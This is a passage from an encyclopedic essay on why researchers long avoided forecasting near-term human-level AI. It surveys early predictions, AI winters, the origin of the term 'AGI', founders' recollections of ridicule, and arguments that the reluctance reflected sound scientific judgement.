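# The Stigma Attached to Forecasting Near-Term Human-Level AI

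## What forecasts of human-level AI are, and how they fell into disrepute

Human-level AI is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive since the 1950s. Several of them have said that, for much of that time, researchers who publicly predicted an early date could expect their colleagues to think less of them. People still dispute whether these researchers deserved that reaction and how much it skewed other people's forecasts.

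People in the field call a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive a timeline. A short timeline puts it within roughly ten years, and a long one puts it several decades away or later. The most useful timelines spread probabilities over dates, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. The mathematician I. J. Good came close to this in 1959, in a report that Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a review of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. Good guessed that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a date between 1972 and 1989. He kept revising his forecast, and by 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1977 John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, gave a range so wide that it was unlikely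 to be wrong, telling a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years".

### What counts as human level

Two people can give very different dates for human-level AI solely because they define it differently. In 2005, for example, Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and an early leader of the field, proposed judging machines by the jobs they could do. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints his sample of 22 occupations from a national job listing. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader and financial examiner, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide and small engine repairer. At least eight of the 22 are plainly manual work.

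A researcher's timeline for human-level AI depends partly on how they define the term. Suppose a researcher expects software to do desk jobs in ten years and robots to do physical jobs, such as roofing and dishwashing, in forty. Their timeline is ten years if human-level AI means doing intellectual work, but forty if it means doing everything people do for pay, which was Nilsson's standard.

The date also depends on how much the machine is allowed to cost. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies AI forecasting, points out that a machine that matches people at unlimited expense could come well before one cheap enough to replace them, and that it is hard to say how long before. Machines are also better at some skills than others, so if a machine must equal people at every skill, the first one to qualify will be far better than people at many of them, and "human-level" will describe it poorly.

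More capable models have not settled any of this. Fortune (2026) describes a scoring scheme from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which splits general intelligence into ten cognitive domains. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 and since overtaken by newer models, scored 57%. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, readers argued over an essay that answered yes, "by reasonable standards". One of them, Patrick Lin, objected that the essay seemed to depend on behaviourism, roughly the view that acting intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. Benchmark results will not resolve that disagreement, because it is about the definition.

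### From open optimism to narrow problems

The usual story is that the founders of AI promised thinking machines within a generation, failed, and left their successors embarrassed. Muehlhauser read several histories, then tracked down many of the predictions in their original sources. He found the story broadly true, but some of its most famous details exaggerated.

Early AI researchers were optimistic. Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk that machines would "in a visible future" handle the whole range of problems that human minds do, and he predicted that a computer would become the world's chess champion within ten years, though it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Some of this confidence came from chess, because many early researchers believed that a few principles underlay all intelligent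 behaviour, and that whoever found them in chess could apply them to everything else. Others thought it would take only a few years to work out how people think.

Two of the most quoted predictions are less clearly about human-level AI. One is Simon's, from 1960, that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. But Simon may still have meant it, because a worker who is worse than a machine at everything still has a comparative advantage in whatever the worker is least bad at. The passage is therefore consistent with a machine that can do every human job.

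The other is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described things he never saw. The article also misspells the name of the robot it is about and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". These problems are good reason to stop using the quotation, but they are much weaker evidence that Minsky was more cautious in 1970 than the quotation suggests, since Muehlhauser could find no trace before 1981 of the more cautious view Minsky later claimed to have held.

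It is harder to tell how many researchers shared this optimism. Most early AI publications give no dates, and Muehlhauser suggests that optimists had more reason than sceptics to write down their expectations. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where the field took shape, wrote in 1963 that machines overtaking people was a long way off, if it ever happened. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, was more sceptical still. On a 1961 panel, McCarthy told him that his picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce answered point by point and said he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Shannon and Pierce are nearly the only known examples, and Muehlhauser looked for more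 pessimistic forecasts from early AI scientists but found none. The best evidence that not everyone shared the founders' optimism is a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% of whom thought adult human-level machines were more than fifty years off.

Several AI research programs then lost their funding. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse after promises go unmet, and historians disagree about when the first one began. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text or was about to, and the US government cancelled its funding for the work. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, after which support for that research almost disappeared. In Britain the Lighthill report of 1973 gave the government grounds to end support for AI at all but two universities.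 Nilsson, however, remembered 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had seen how hard the general problem was and had learned to be careful about making bold predictions.

The 1980s boom did little to revive those predictions, because it was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One of these, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the industry as a whole grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Veteran researchers were uneasy. In 1984, near the height of the excitement, Drew McDermott opened a panel of senior AI scientists by warning that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI Winter" unless the field disciplined itself and educated the public. The slump he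 feared came at the end of the decade, and historians later used the phrase as a label for it.

Explicit forecasts nearly vanished in these years. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them from the roboticist Hans Moravec. But the collection is lopsided, with 23 of its 65 forecasts coming from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s. The contractors who assembled it were working with an institute that a member of that circle had co-founded. A search that started with the machine learning community might have found more forecasts from this period.

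By the 1990s, according to a 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, AI researchers had a reputation for making vain promises. They became reluctant to make any predictions and avoided mentioning "human level" AI for fear of being called "wild-eyed dreamer[s]". This is an encyclopedia's summary, and it doesn't count how many researchers had this fear. The article also says that researchers achieved commercial success and academic respect by working on specific sub-problems where they could verify their results. In speech recognition, for example, funders can track progress by the error rate.

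Some of the founders disliked the field's move away from general problem-solving. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described a major shift from general problem-solvers to specialised "performance programs", and predicted, too early, that the field would soon turn back. McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, granted that progress on the general problem had been slow. He thought this and the demand to exploit what already worked had led many colleagues to mistakenly redefine AI, sometimes in ways that ruled out the original goal.

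### "Be Serious!"

Nilsson returned to the subject in 2005 with an article in *AI Magazine* called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" Its main proposal was what he called the employment test, which would measure progress in AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Alan Turing had suggested judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation.

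He argued that the field should move up that scale by building general-purpose, educable systems. These would start with a modest but broad set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and people could then teach them to do any of the jobs. He did not want a separate program for each of thousands of occupations, though that approach would have suited the habits of the 1990s very well.

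The title imitates a colleague laughing at the goal of human-level AI. Nilsson, a leading figure with decades of work in the field, expected that response from readers of the field's own magazine and considered it a fair joke to open with. This is only suggestive evidence of how researchers then regarded the goal, because it is one title rather than a survey, and the magazine did print the article. The title may also be Nilsson telling his colleagues to be serious. He expected even those who strove for human-level AI to complain that the test was far too difficult, and he replied by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since "humans do all of those things".

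Three years later, in a Stanford lecture titled *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) listed some two dozen technical tools that AI had produced and the fields using them, from genomics to geology. Still puzzled, he ended the slide by remarking that little work was going toward human-level AI and asking why.

### A separate name

A few researchers were doing that work, and they had trouble deciding what to call it. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Goertzel learned years later that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase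 in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, to describe systems that would rival or surpass the human brain.

Part of the difficulty in choosing a name was avoiding offence. "Real AI" implied that everyone else's was fake. "Strong AI" was already in use, but Goertzel thought it needlessly insulting to imply that other people's systems were weak. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" a different meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The editors also disliked "human-level" because they saw no good way to measure systems built very differently from humans against a human standard.

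*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) loosely defined AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve many kinds of complex problems and learn to solve new ones that they didn't know about when they were built. The editors wanted a name for this work because it had none and had kept "a very low profile". They also wanted to distinguish it from "narrow AI", their term for programs that do only one thing, such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases. They wrote that AGI research had "gotten a bit of a bad reputation", as if building AGI were like building a perpetual motion machine.

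The term spread through meetings before it reached the public. According to web3.lu (2013), Goertzel, Pei Wang and two others were organising as the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute in 2006, fifty years after Dartmouth, and a series of AGI conferences followed. By 2012 the term was back in *AI Magazine*, where Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopted Nilsson's 2005 goal and complained that the field had "largely settled for" narrow systems. Today AGI is the most common name for human-level AI that works across many domains.

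### Stigma and ordinary disagreement

Stigma is a social or professional penalty for stating a view, imposed regardless of the evidence offered. It becomes a taboo when the penalty is severe enough that most people avoid the subject altogether. A patent examiner similarly rejects a perpetual motion machine without checking the details of its design. Goertzel and Pennachin complained that people refused to consider AGI without the same justification, since physics rules out perpetual motion but no known science rules out AGI.

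Disagreement, even rude disagreement, differs from stigma because a better argument can change the outcome. In 1961 Pierce told an audience why he thought McCarthy was wrong, and neither man was disgraced. Peter Kassan, a computer scientist, similarly wrote a long attack on the prospects of human-level AI for *Skeptic* magazine, in response to the launch in March 2005 of a company that aimed to build it through neuroscience. Kassan had no patience with decades of promises that human-level AI would arrive soon, but he explained why he thought the problem was harder than anyone had expected, and a reader could answer his reasons. He also remarked that newspapers across the United States had picked up the announcement because the founder was Jeff Hawkins, the wealthy and respected inventor of the PalmPilot. Hawkins's standing gave him protection that a graduate student with the same plan would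 have lacked.

In practice, stigma and rejection based on evidence overlap. A field can reject an idea on good evidence and then keep sneering at it out of habit after the evidence has changed. To judge a particular case, it helps to ask whether a stronger argument would have reduced the penalty for speaking.

A stigma can affect forecasts in three ways: people keep quiet, leave the field or never enter it, or come to believe the respectable view. In an imaginary field of 100 researchers, 30 expect human-level AI within twenty years, and stigma affects 20 of those 30.

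Suppose 30 of the 100 people in a field expect human-level AI at an early date, and stigma affects 20 of them. If the 20 keep quiet, only ten people give the early date in public, but an anonymous poll still shows all 30. If the 20 leave the field or never enter it, the poll shows ten believers among the remaining 80, or 12.5%. If they adopt the opinion of their teachers and colleagues, it shows ten in 100. Only silence leaves a gap between what people say and what they think. If people leave, human-level AI may also arrive later because fewer people are working on it.

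In a chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's book, Peter Voss explained why so few people in AI worked on general intelligence. By his count, 80% did not believe in general intelligence as a concept. Of the rest, 80% thought human-level AI was impossible or a very long way off. Of those still left, 80% worked on narrow problems for commercial or "academic-political" reasons. General AI was therefore unfashionable and got little respect or funding, which drew in even fewer people. Voss, who was building a general system and had his own approach to promote, called the figures a caricature. Taken at face value, they imply that disbelief kept 96 of every 100 people in AI from working on general intelligence, and that career pressure kept away about three of the remaining four.

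Even in a partisan's account, most of the missing researchers stayed away because they did not believe in the project. It is hard to know where that disbelief came from, since people with different reasons for it would give the same answer in a survey. Voss thought that some had learned it from experience, having tried to build such a system in their youth and failed. Others, he wrote, had been "conditioned" by decades of specialised work not to see the point, which is closer to adopting the prevailing opinion of their field.

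## The view that a taboo kept researchers silent

Voss thought most people in AI avoided general intelligence because they did not believe in it. Others who worked in or near the field give more weight to fear. They say a fair number of researchers thought human-level AI was possible, and some thought it might come soon, but they kept to safer subjects because they expected colleagues to take them for cranks or salesmen if they said so. Students never heard respected researchers discuss human-level AI, so they concluded that none of them believed in it.

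The best-known witnesses are Andrew Ng, Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who recall events from about 2000 to 2015. Legg, Hassabis and Altman founded companies that benefit from the story that people once laughed at them. Their accounts may still be true, but the details of what each man says happened are important.

### Respectable scientists and cold fusion

Around 2006 Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who later co-founded the research group Google Brain, helped organise a workshop on building human-level AI at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Nearly 17 years later, in *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, he wrote that AGI had been controversial at the time of the workshop and still was.

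Ng blamed hype. AGI would be enormously valuable, and the subject is so technical that even experts struggle to judge which approaches are feasible. Entrepreneurs could therefore argue that a company with a 1% chance of building it might be worth a great deal. About a decade before the letter, he wrote, hype from company founders and the business leaders who believed them "made many respectable scientists shy away from talking about it". He compared AGI to cold fusion, where hopes of cheap, unlimited electricity had failed so often that for a time even responsible scientists risked their reputations by discussing it.

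Ng's account is useful because he wasn't claiming to have been right. He wrote that there was no telling when or whether AGI would arrive. In his letter, he described scientists avoiding a subject, but he didn't say that anyone mocked him for the workshop, and the only people he described as risking their reputations worked on fusion.

His explanation also doesn't account for the controversy over AGI in 2006, because he dates the hype to the early 2010s. The broken promises of earlier decades are a likelier cause. The workshop is evidence against the strictest version of the taboo, since one of the field's main conferences accepted a meeting on exactly this subject. Ng remembers those years with some nostalgia. Deep learning researchers were then a very small group, but he thinks a larger share of them worked on algorithms that might help to mimic how the brain learns. If he is right, the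 ambition was fairly common among deep learning researchers and became less common as more people joined them.

### Legg's forecast

Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, has held almost the same timeline for more than two decades. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he formed it as a young software engineer after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and repeated the figure in a 2011 interview on the online forum LessWrong. In December 2025 he still gave that figure for "minimal AGI", his term for a system that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. He was speaking on the podcast of his employer, Google DeepMind, in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), where the host introduced him as someone who had been talking about AGI since it was "the lunatic fringe".

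TIME reports that until 2023 most AI researchers dismissed Legg's forecasts. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. "Both of them thought I was pretty crazy having that prediction," Legg told the magazine. They then abruptly changed their minds, and by the time of the profile they expected human-level AI within five to twenty years.

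Of the four men's accounts, Legg's bears most directly on timelines, because people objected to a date, while the others mostly describe reactions to an aim. But Legg is reporting what other people thought of his forecast, and people can think a forecast is crazy without punishing the forecaster. Hinton and Bengio also changed their minds, which suggests that better evidence could persuade them, as it can persuade people in an ordinary disagreement, even if they have been rude.

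Legg's early career suggests that the field did not shut him out. In 2003 he began a doctorate at an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. His thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a notable prize, and by 2009 he had a research post at University College London. Still, he may have found one of the few places that would take him. His supervisor in Lugano, Marcus Hutter, later joined DeepMind himself, so he was not a typical academic of the period.

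The profile also describes how Legg interviewed job candidates at DeepMind. He would talk openly about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it might bring, and watch their reactions, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He wanted people who were comfortable thinking well beyond the current state of the art. This interview practice is better evidence than a remark about two famous colleagues, since an employer has little reason to test for a reaction he seldom sees. It also means that DeepMind chose its staff partly for their indifference to the stigma, so its success in hiring is weaker evidence about the attitudes of researchers in general than it seems.

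### DeepMind looks for money

At University College London, Legg met Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer who had turned to neuroscience. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, with the declared aim of building AGI.

DeepMind's first public appearance was a talk by Hassabis in San Francisco in August 2010. According to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), Hassabis said he would be discussing approaches to building something, then paused before naming it as "AGI". Hodson writes that it was as though Hassabis had only just realised he was stating his ambition out loud.

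The pause is weak evidence of a taboo, although the scene is often a reader's first picture of it. Hassabis refused to be interviewed for the article, so the interpretation is Hodson's. Hodson also describes him walking to the podium like a man trying to control his nerves, which may explain the pause. The word cannot have surprised anyone in the hall, because the talk was titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI".

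The audience was also unusually friendly. The meeting was the Singularity Summit, named after the moment when, according to some futurists, machines will begin to improve themselves too fast for people to keep up. Other talks had titles such as "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". Hassabis's argument was more sober. He said that one group of researchers had tried and failed to write down all the rules of thought, and that another was trying to copy the brain's physical wiring, which was like studying a spreadsheet program by examining the computer's transistors. He proposed to borrow the brain's general methods of processing information instead. A neuroscientist could have given much of this talk at an ordinary conference. Giving it at the Summit associated AGI with the defeat of ageing, which may have put off some cautious scientists who had no strong view about AGI itself.

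Hassabis attended to raise money. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel already supported the goal, and had said at the previous year's Summit that his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to come. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

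Someone who believes in the taboo can point out that 70% of the money came from a single investor who was already convinced, but a company like DeepMind would have had trouble with investors anyway. Hassabis recently recalled pitching a few venture capitalists in 2010 on a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. "And people were quite confused," he says (McDowell, 2026). According to *The Thinking Game*, a documentary about the company, investors wanted to know how it would make a profit, which is hard to explain when the product is years of research away. An investor with no opinion about AGI could have turned DeepMind down for that reason.

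The shortage of money was not severe either. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, concludes that the company had adequate funding when it started and only gradually ran into the limits that led it to sell. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, by Hodson's figure, a little over three years after its official founding. Hodson says that DeepMind's reputation grew rapidly and that it attracted talented recruits, many from Europe. *The Thinking Game* adds that some candidates were wary at their interviews, but attributes this to DeepMind's lack of any public presence in its first two years, which left them unsure what to make of it.

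Hassabis remembers milder opposition from academics than the story of a taboo suggests. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), he recalls that his professors were sceptical of his passion for AI, especially his wish to pursue it in a company. "I never cared about that," he said. Professors might react the same way to a promising student in any subject, and he doesn't mention any harm from their scepticism.

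Hassabis put it more strongly in an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, where he said that in 2010 almost nobody was working in AI and "everyone thought AI was a dead end". This is wrong about AI in general, since Nilsson's 2008 Stanford lecture had already listed plenty of AI tools that other fields were using. It is closer to the truth if Hassabis meant work on general intelligence. He also recalled that Legg used to publish blog posts predicting that AGI would arrive about 20 years after the company was founded, and said that they were "pretty much on track". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he now sees a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. A forecast looks more impressive if everybody else had given up on the field, so there is reason to discount his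 account of how AI was seen in 2010.

The blog posts themselves are harder to discount. Legg publicly predicted a date for AGI under his own name while his company was seeking investors and recruiting researchers, and it found enough of both.

### OpenAI's launch

Altman became president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, in 2014 and wanted to back ambitious technology. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he says he looked for AGI projects to fund and found only one or two besides DeepMind. Fear could explain the shortage, but disbelief explains it equally well, because people rarely start companies to do what they think is impossible.

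At the end of 2015, Sam Altman and several others, including the prominent deep learning researcher Ilya Sutskever, announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that would work on AGI. In March 2023, Altman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI had been "badly mocked" for a long time, and that people thought its founders were "batshit insane" when it launched. He recalled that an eminent AI scientist at a large industrial laboratory had privately messaged individual reporters. According to him, the scientist told them that the people at OpenAI weren't very good, that it was ridiculous to talk about AGI, and that they shouldn't be giving OpenAI any time. Altman thought this showed the level of "pettiness and rancor" in the field.

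Sam Altman gave a similar account in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* to Garry Tan, who later took Altman's old job as head of the firm. He told Tan that OpenAI had said from the beginning that it was going after AGI, at a time when "you weren't allowed to say that". Tan agreed that there had been "a rash of criticism".

If the story of the private messages is accurate, the scientist was trying to stop a rival group from getting a hearing, in a place where the group could not reply. That is worse than scorn, and it comes closer to enforcing a taboo than any other incident these four men describe.

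Altman's account is also second-hand, since the messages went to reporters and he must have learned about them from somebody else. He named neither the scientist nor any of the reporters. He told the story while explaining how OpenAI would withstand pressure from its competitors, and it helped him illustrate the company's toughness. Fridman responded that OpenAI and DeepMind had been "brave enough to talk about AGI in the face of mockery".

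Some of the contempt may have had little to do with AGI. A scientist at a large industrial laboratory had reason to dislike a new competitor for staff, and the complaint that the founders weren't very good was about their ability. There were also grounds for doubting the project. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI began with "no idea", not even a sketch of one, and spent its early years stumbling from problem to problem. Even at DeepMind, which shared the goal, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as all brute force and no intelligence, according to the review of Mallaby's book.

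OpenAI's founders were also not promising AGI soon. Earlier in 2015, Altman had written on his blog that machine intelligence beyond human level was probably still decades away, and that most people in the field felt it was many years off. The reaction he describes was therefore to people who named AGI as their goal but expected it to take a fairly long time. A researcher who predicted AGI in ten years could reasonably have expected a worse reception.

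Google's purchase of DeepMind did not make the goal respectable either, if Altman is right about the mood less than two years later. As Ng pointed out, an investor can profit from a company that has one chance in a hundred of succeeding, whereas a scientist who backs the same idea will probably be wrong. The two companies' success in raising money is good evidence that investors did not shun AGI, but much weaker evidence about what a junior academic risked by discussing it.

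By October 2020 the argument was at least taking place in the open. That month *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation by Will Douglas Heaven (2020), *Artificial general intelligence: are we close, and does it even make sense to try?* The magazine's introduction called thinking machines the field's "most divisive idea", which they could not have been unless people on both sides were willing to discuss them.

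### How researchers changed the subject

In 2022, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, gave the fullest explanation of how the silence might have worked. He wrote it during an argument about why people who knew of the dangers would still try to build AGI. One participant thought nobody had made the case for the dangers clearly enough, and another thought people resist an argument when their salary depends on doing so.

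Bensinger disagreed with the first and thought the second had only a small part of the answer. He argued that there was already plenty of introductory writing about the risks, and that machine learning researchers could talk far more about AGI than they did without coming close to losing their jobs. He thought the problem was that researchers were too slow to learn that their colleagues had changed their minds. A researcher who became convinced that AGI mattered would usually not tell colleagues, for fear of sounding weird or like an outsider. Colleagues might also hear it as an attack on the field. Most scientists have no training in forecasting a technology or steering it away from harm, so those who accepted the idea felt nervous and alone, with no institution to support them.

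Bensinger also saw a conflict of interest in how researchers describe their work. They have an incentive to play up what AI might do, so that it sounds important, but also to play it down, so that they sound serious. He thought that nobody could describe the future of AI both accurately and concretely without sounding like science fiction, and that researchers had developed evasions to avoid trying.

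Some researchers, Bensinger wrote, say nothing and turn their attention elsewhere. Others turn every conversation about the future into one about terminology by objecting that "AGI" is the wrong label. Still others mention the long-term effects of AI only vaguely, or tie them to a familiar goal such as curing cancer, without discussing how AI would do it or what automated medicine would mean for society. It is acceptable to say that AI will transform the world someday, if one gives no years or probabilities, or that the change will be gradual. Bensinger thought many researchers talked as if machines would take another 50 to 250 years to reach human level and as long again to go far beyond it, though few stated or defended this view. A researcher can also say that scientists do research and leave the future to others, or, most drastically, treat any discussion of the subject as irresponsible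 speculation.

Some of these evasions are familiar from panel discussions on AI, but a sincere person would often say the same things. Complaining about labels can be a way to avoid the question, but people do give dates decades apart because they define human-level AI differently. A researcher who expects gradual change will say so, and one who has no idea when AGI will arrive is being honest by refusing to name a year. Bensinger offered no count of how often researchers used each evasion and no way to tell the evasive from the sincere. He also belonged to an organisation that had spent years trying to get the field's attention, with limited success, and an explanation based on other people's nervousness was convenient for it.

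The charge of irresponsible speculation is the easiest to tell apart from honest disagreement. Bensinger observed that people who made this charge considered it irresponsible even to argue that AGI was a century away and therefore not worth discussing. That fits the definition of stigma as a penalty applied regardless of the evidence. But such a rule would silence a researcher who expected AGI in 200 years as well as one who expected it in ten, so by itself it need not make published forecasts too long. Allowing researchers to say "someday" has a different effect, because those with long timelines can express them vaguely while those with short timelines have nothing safe to say.

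Someone from a large technology company gave Bensinger a more mundane explanation, that people in machine learning were so absorbed in everyday technical problems that they had neither the time nor the incentive to form their own ideas about the distant future. Some had said that it was hard enough to make the systems do anything useful, and that they could not imagine one improving itself. This is only one person's impression, but it comes from outside the companies founded to build AGI, and the person did not claim to have been vindicated.

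Bensinger was describing pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks the others do not. If he was right, a confidential survey should find more interest in AGI than researchers believe their colleagues have. If most researchers were instead merely busy and doubtful, it should find no such gap. In a survey the same year, language researchers reported both their own views and what they believed their colleagues thought.

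### Ridicule, avoidance and damaged careers

The reported consequences of talking about AGI range from mild disapproval to the loss of a livelihood, and there is much less evidence for the more serious ones.

Good evidence shows that people ridiculed AGI. Legg and Altman both describe the ridicule, years apart and in connection with different companies. The best evidence, though, was written before anyone knew how AGI research would turn out, when there was no triumph to embellish. Nilsson put "Be Serious!" in a title in 2005, and Goertzel and Pennachin complained in 2007 that people regarded AGI as something like perpetual motion. None of these sources shows how common the ridicule was. Nobody counted how many researchers sneered at AGI in 2005 or 2010, how many were polite about it, and how many never thought about it.

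There is also good evidence that researchers avoided the subject, from Ng's respectable scientists to Altman's search for projects to fund, but the cause is uncertain. A researcher might work on something else because they fear ridicule, think the problem is hopeless or prefer a problem with measurable progress. Only the researcher can say which reason applied, and people are not always good judges of their own motives.

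The avoidance was never complete, either. Besides the NeurIPS workshop, there was a series of conferences devoted to AGI, which was still running in 2020. Goertzel, its best-known organiser, appeared that year in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020). Fridman introduced him as the founder of one company, the chief scientist of another and a former director of research at a non-profit institute. An open advocate of AGI could evidently have a career, but none of the posts Fridman listed was at a university. Universities may have been unwilling to hire him, or he may have preferred to work elsewhere.

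There is almost no evidence of actual damage to careers. Ng, Legg, Hassabis and Altman mention no job, grant or paper that anyone lost for taking AGI seriously. Legg finished his doctorate and won a prize for it, and Hassabis reports no harm from ignoring his professors. Altman was an investor and had no academic career to lose. Voss counted career pressure among the reasons people stayed away from AGI, but only as a small one.

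However, these four are the people least likely to have suffered career damage. Journalists interview the founder of DeepMind about the sceptics of 2010 because DeepMind succeeded. A student who wanted to work on general intelligence in 2005 but wrote a thesis on speech recognition on a supervisor's advice has no such story to tell, and may not even consider the change a loss. Referees and grant panels usually work in confidence, and a panel that thought a proposal disreputable would probably have called it unfeasible. Career damage could therefore have been fairly common without leaving much evidence. Rejection letters that include the referees' reasons and recollections from people who left the field would both be far better evidence than more interviews with founders.

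A taboo could have kept researchers silent without ruining any careers. Most researchers had nothing to gain by publishing a timeline, since it would not count towards a job or a grant and nobody could check it for decades. Even minor embarrassment would therefore be enough to keep them quiet. A few jokes from senior colleagues could have discouraged many forecasts, and the researchers who kept theirs private would have had no harm to report.

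## The view that the reluctance was sound scientific judgement

Researchers who refused to give a date for human-level AI may have been right to refuse. A scientist who forecasts something should be able to define it and explain how they estimated when it will come. For most of the field's history, researchers had no agreed definition of human-level AI and no theory for estimating how much work was left. The founders who gave dates anyway mostly got them wrong. On this view, colleagues who thought less of someone for announcing a short timeline were objecting to a claim made without adequate support, as doctors do when someone announces a cure without a trial.

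One person's bad forecast could also harm other researchers, as the AI winters had shown. A panel of senior researchers described the effect in a report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the field's main scientific society. Other computer scientists often regarded AI with suspicion, they wrote, and even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed the statistical rigour of their work. AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

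The argument about funding is a poor defence of the penalty, though. A careful forecast that turns out wrong disappoints funders as much as a careless one, so researchers who want to protect everyone's grants have reason to discourage both. Discouraging careful forecasts for that reason would be stigma, even if it served a good purpose. The complaints about definitions, methods and past failures are different, because a forecaster could answer them by doing better work.

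Some sceptics had at least looked into the question. In 2008 the president of AAAI commissioned a panel on the long-term effects of AI on society, and also asked it to consider timing. Its members included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became well known for dismissing worries about advanced AI.

### Brooks on mistaken predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote one of the most detailed arguments that short timelines come from bad reasoning. He had run a large AI laboratory at MIT and had entered the field to build machines that act like living beings, which he believed was possible in principle. In a September essay, Brooks (2017) listed seven common errors and marked the kinds of prediction each one distorts. He thought four of the errors applied to forecasts of AGI.

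One is a general error about timing. According to Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Brooks gave the example of GPS. The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 to guide bombs, first used them in war in 1991, and nearly cancelled the programme several times before its military came to trust it in the early 2000s. Now runners' watches and the electrical grid depend on it. He believed people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s and were doing so again, but were probably underestimating it in the long run.

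He thought people also read too much into demonstrations. If someone says a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they know what shape a Frisbee is and whether a person can eat one. In 2017 a program could produce the same caption without being able to answer such questions. Words like "learn" and "understand" add to the confusion. Marvin Minsky called them suitcase words, because each holds many meanings. A program that "learns" Go has done only one narrow kind of learning, but readers imagine it learning as a person does.

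The remaining error is what Brooks called "exponentialism". Between 2003 and 2007 the storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. Ten more doublings would have given the 2017 model 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped once customers could carry all their music. He thought there was even less reason to expect exponential progress in AI. Deep learning had taken thirty years to work and nobody had predicted its success, so he called it "an isolated event" and said that no law determines how often such events happen.

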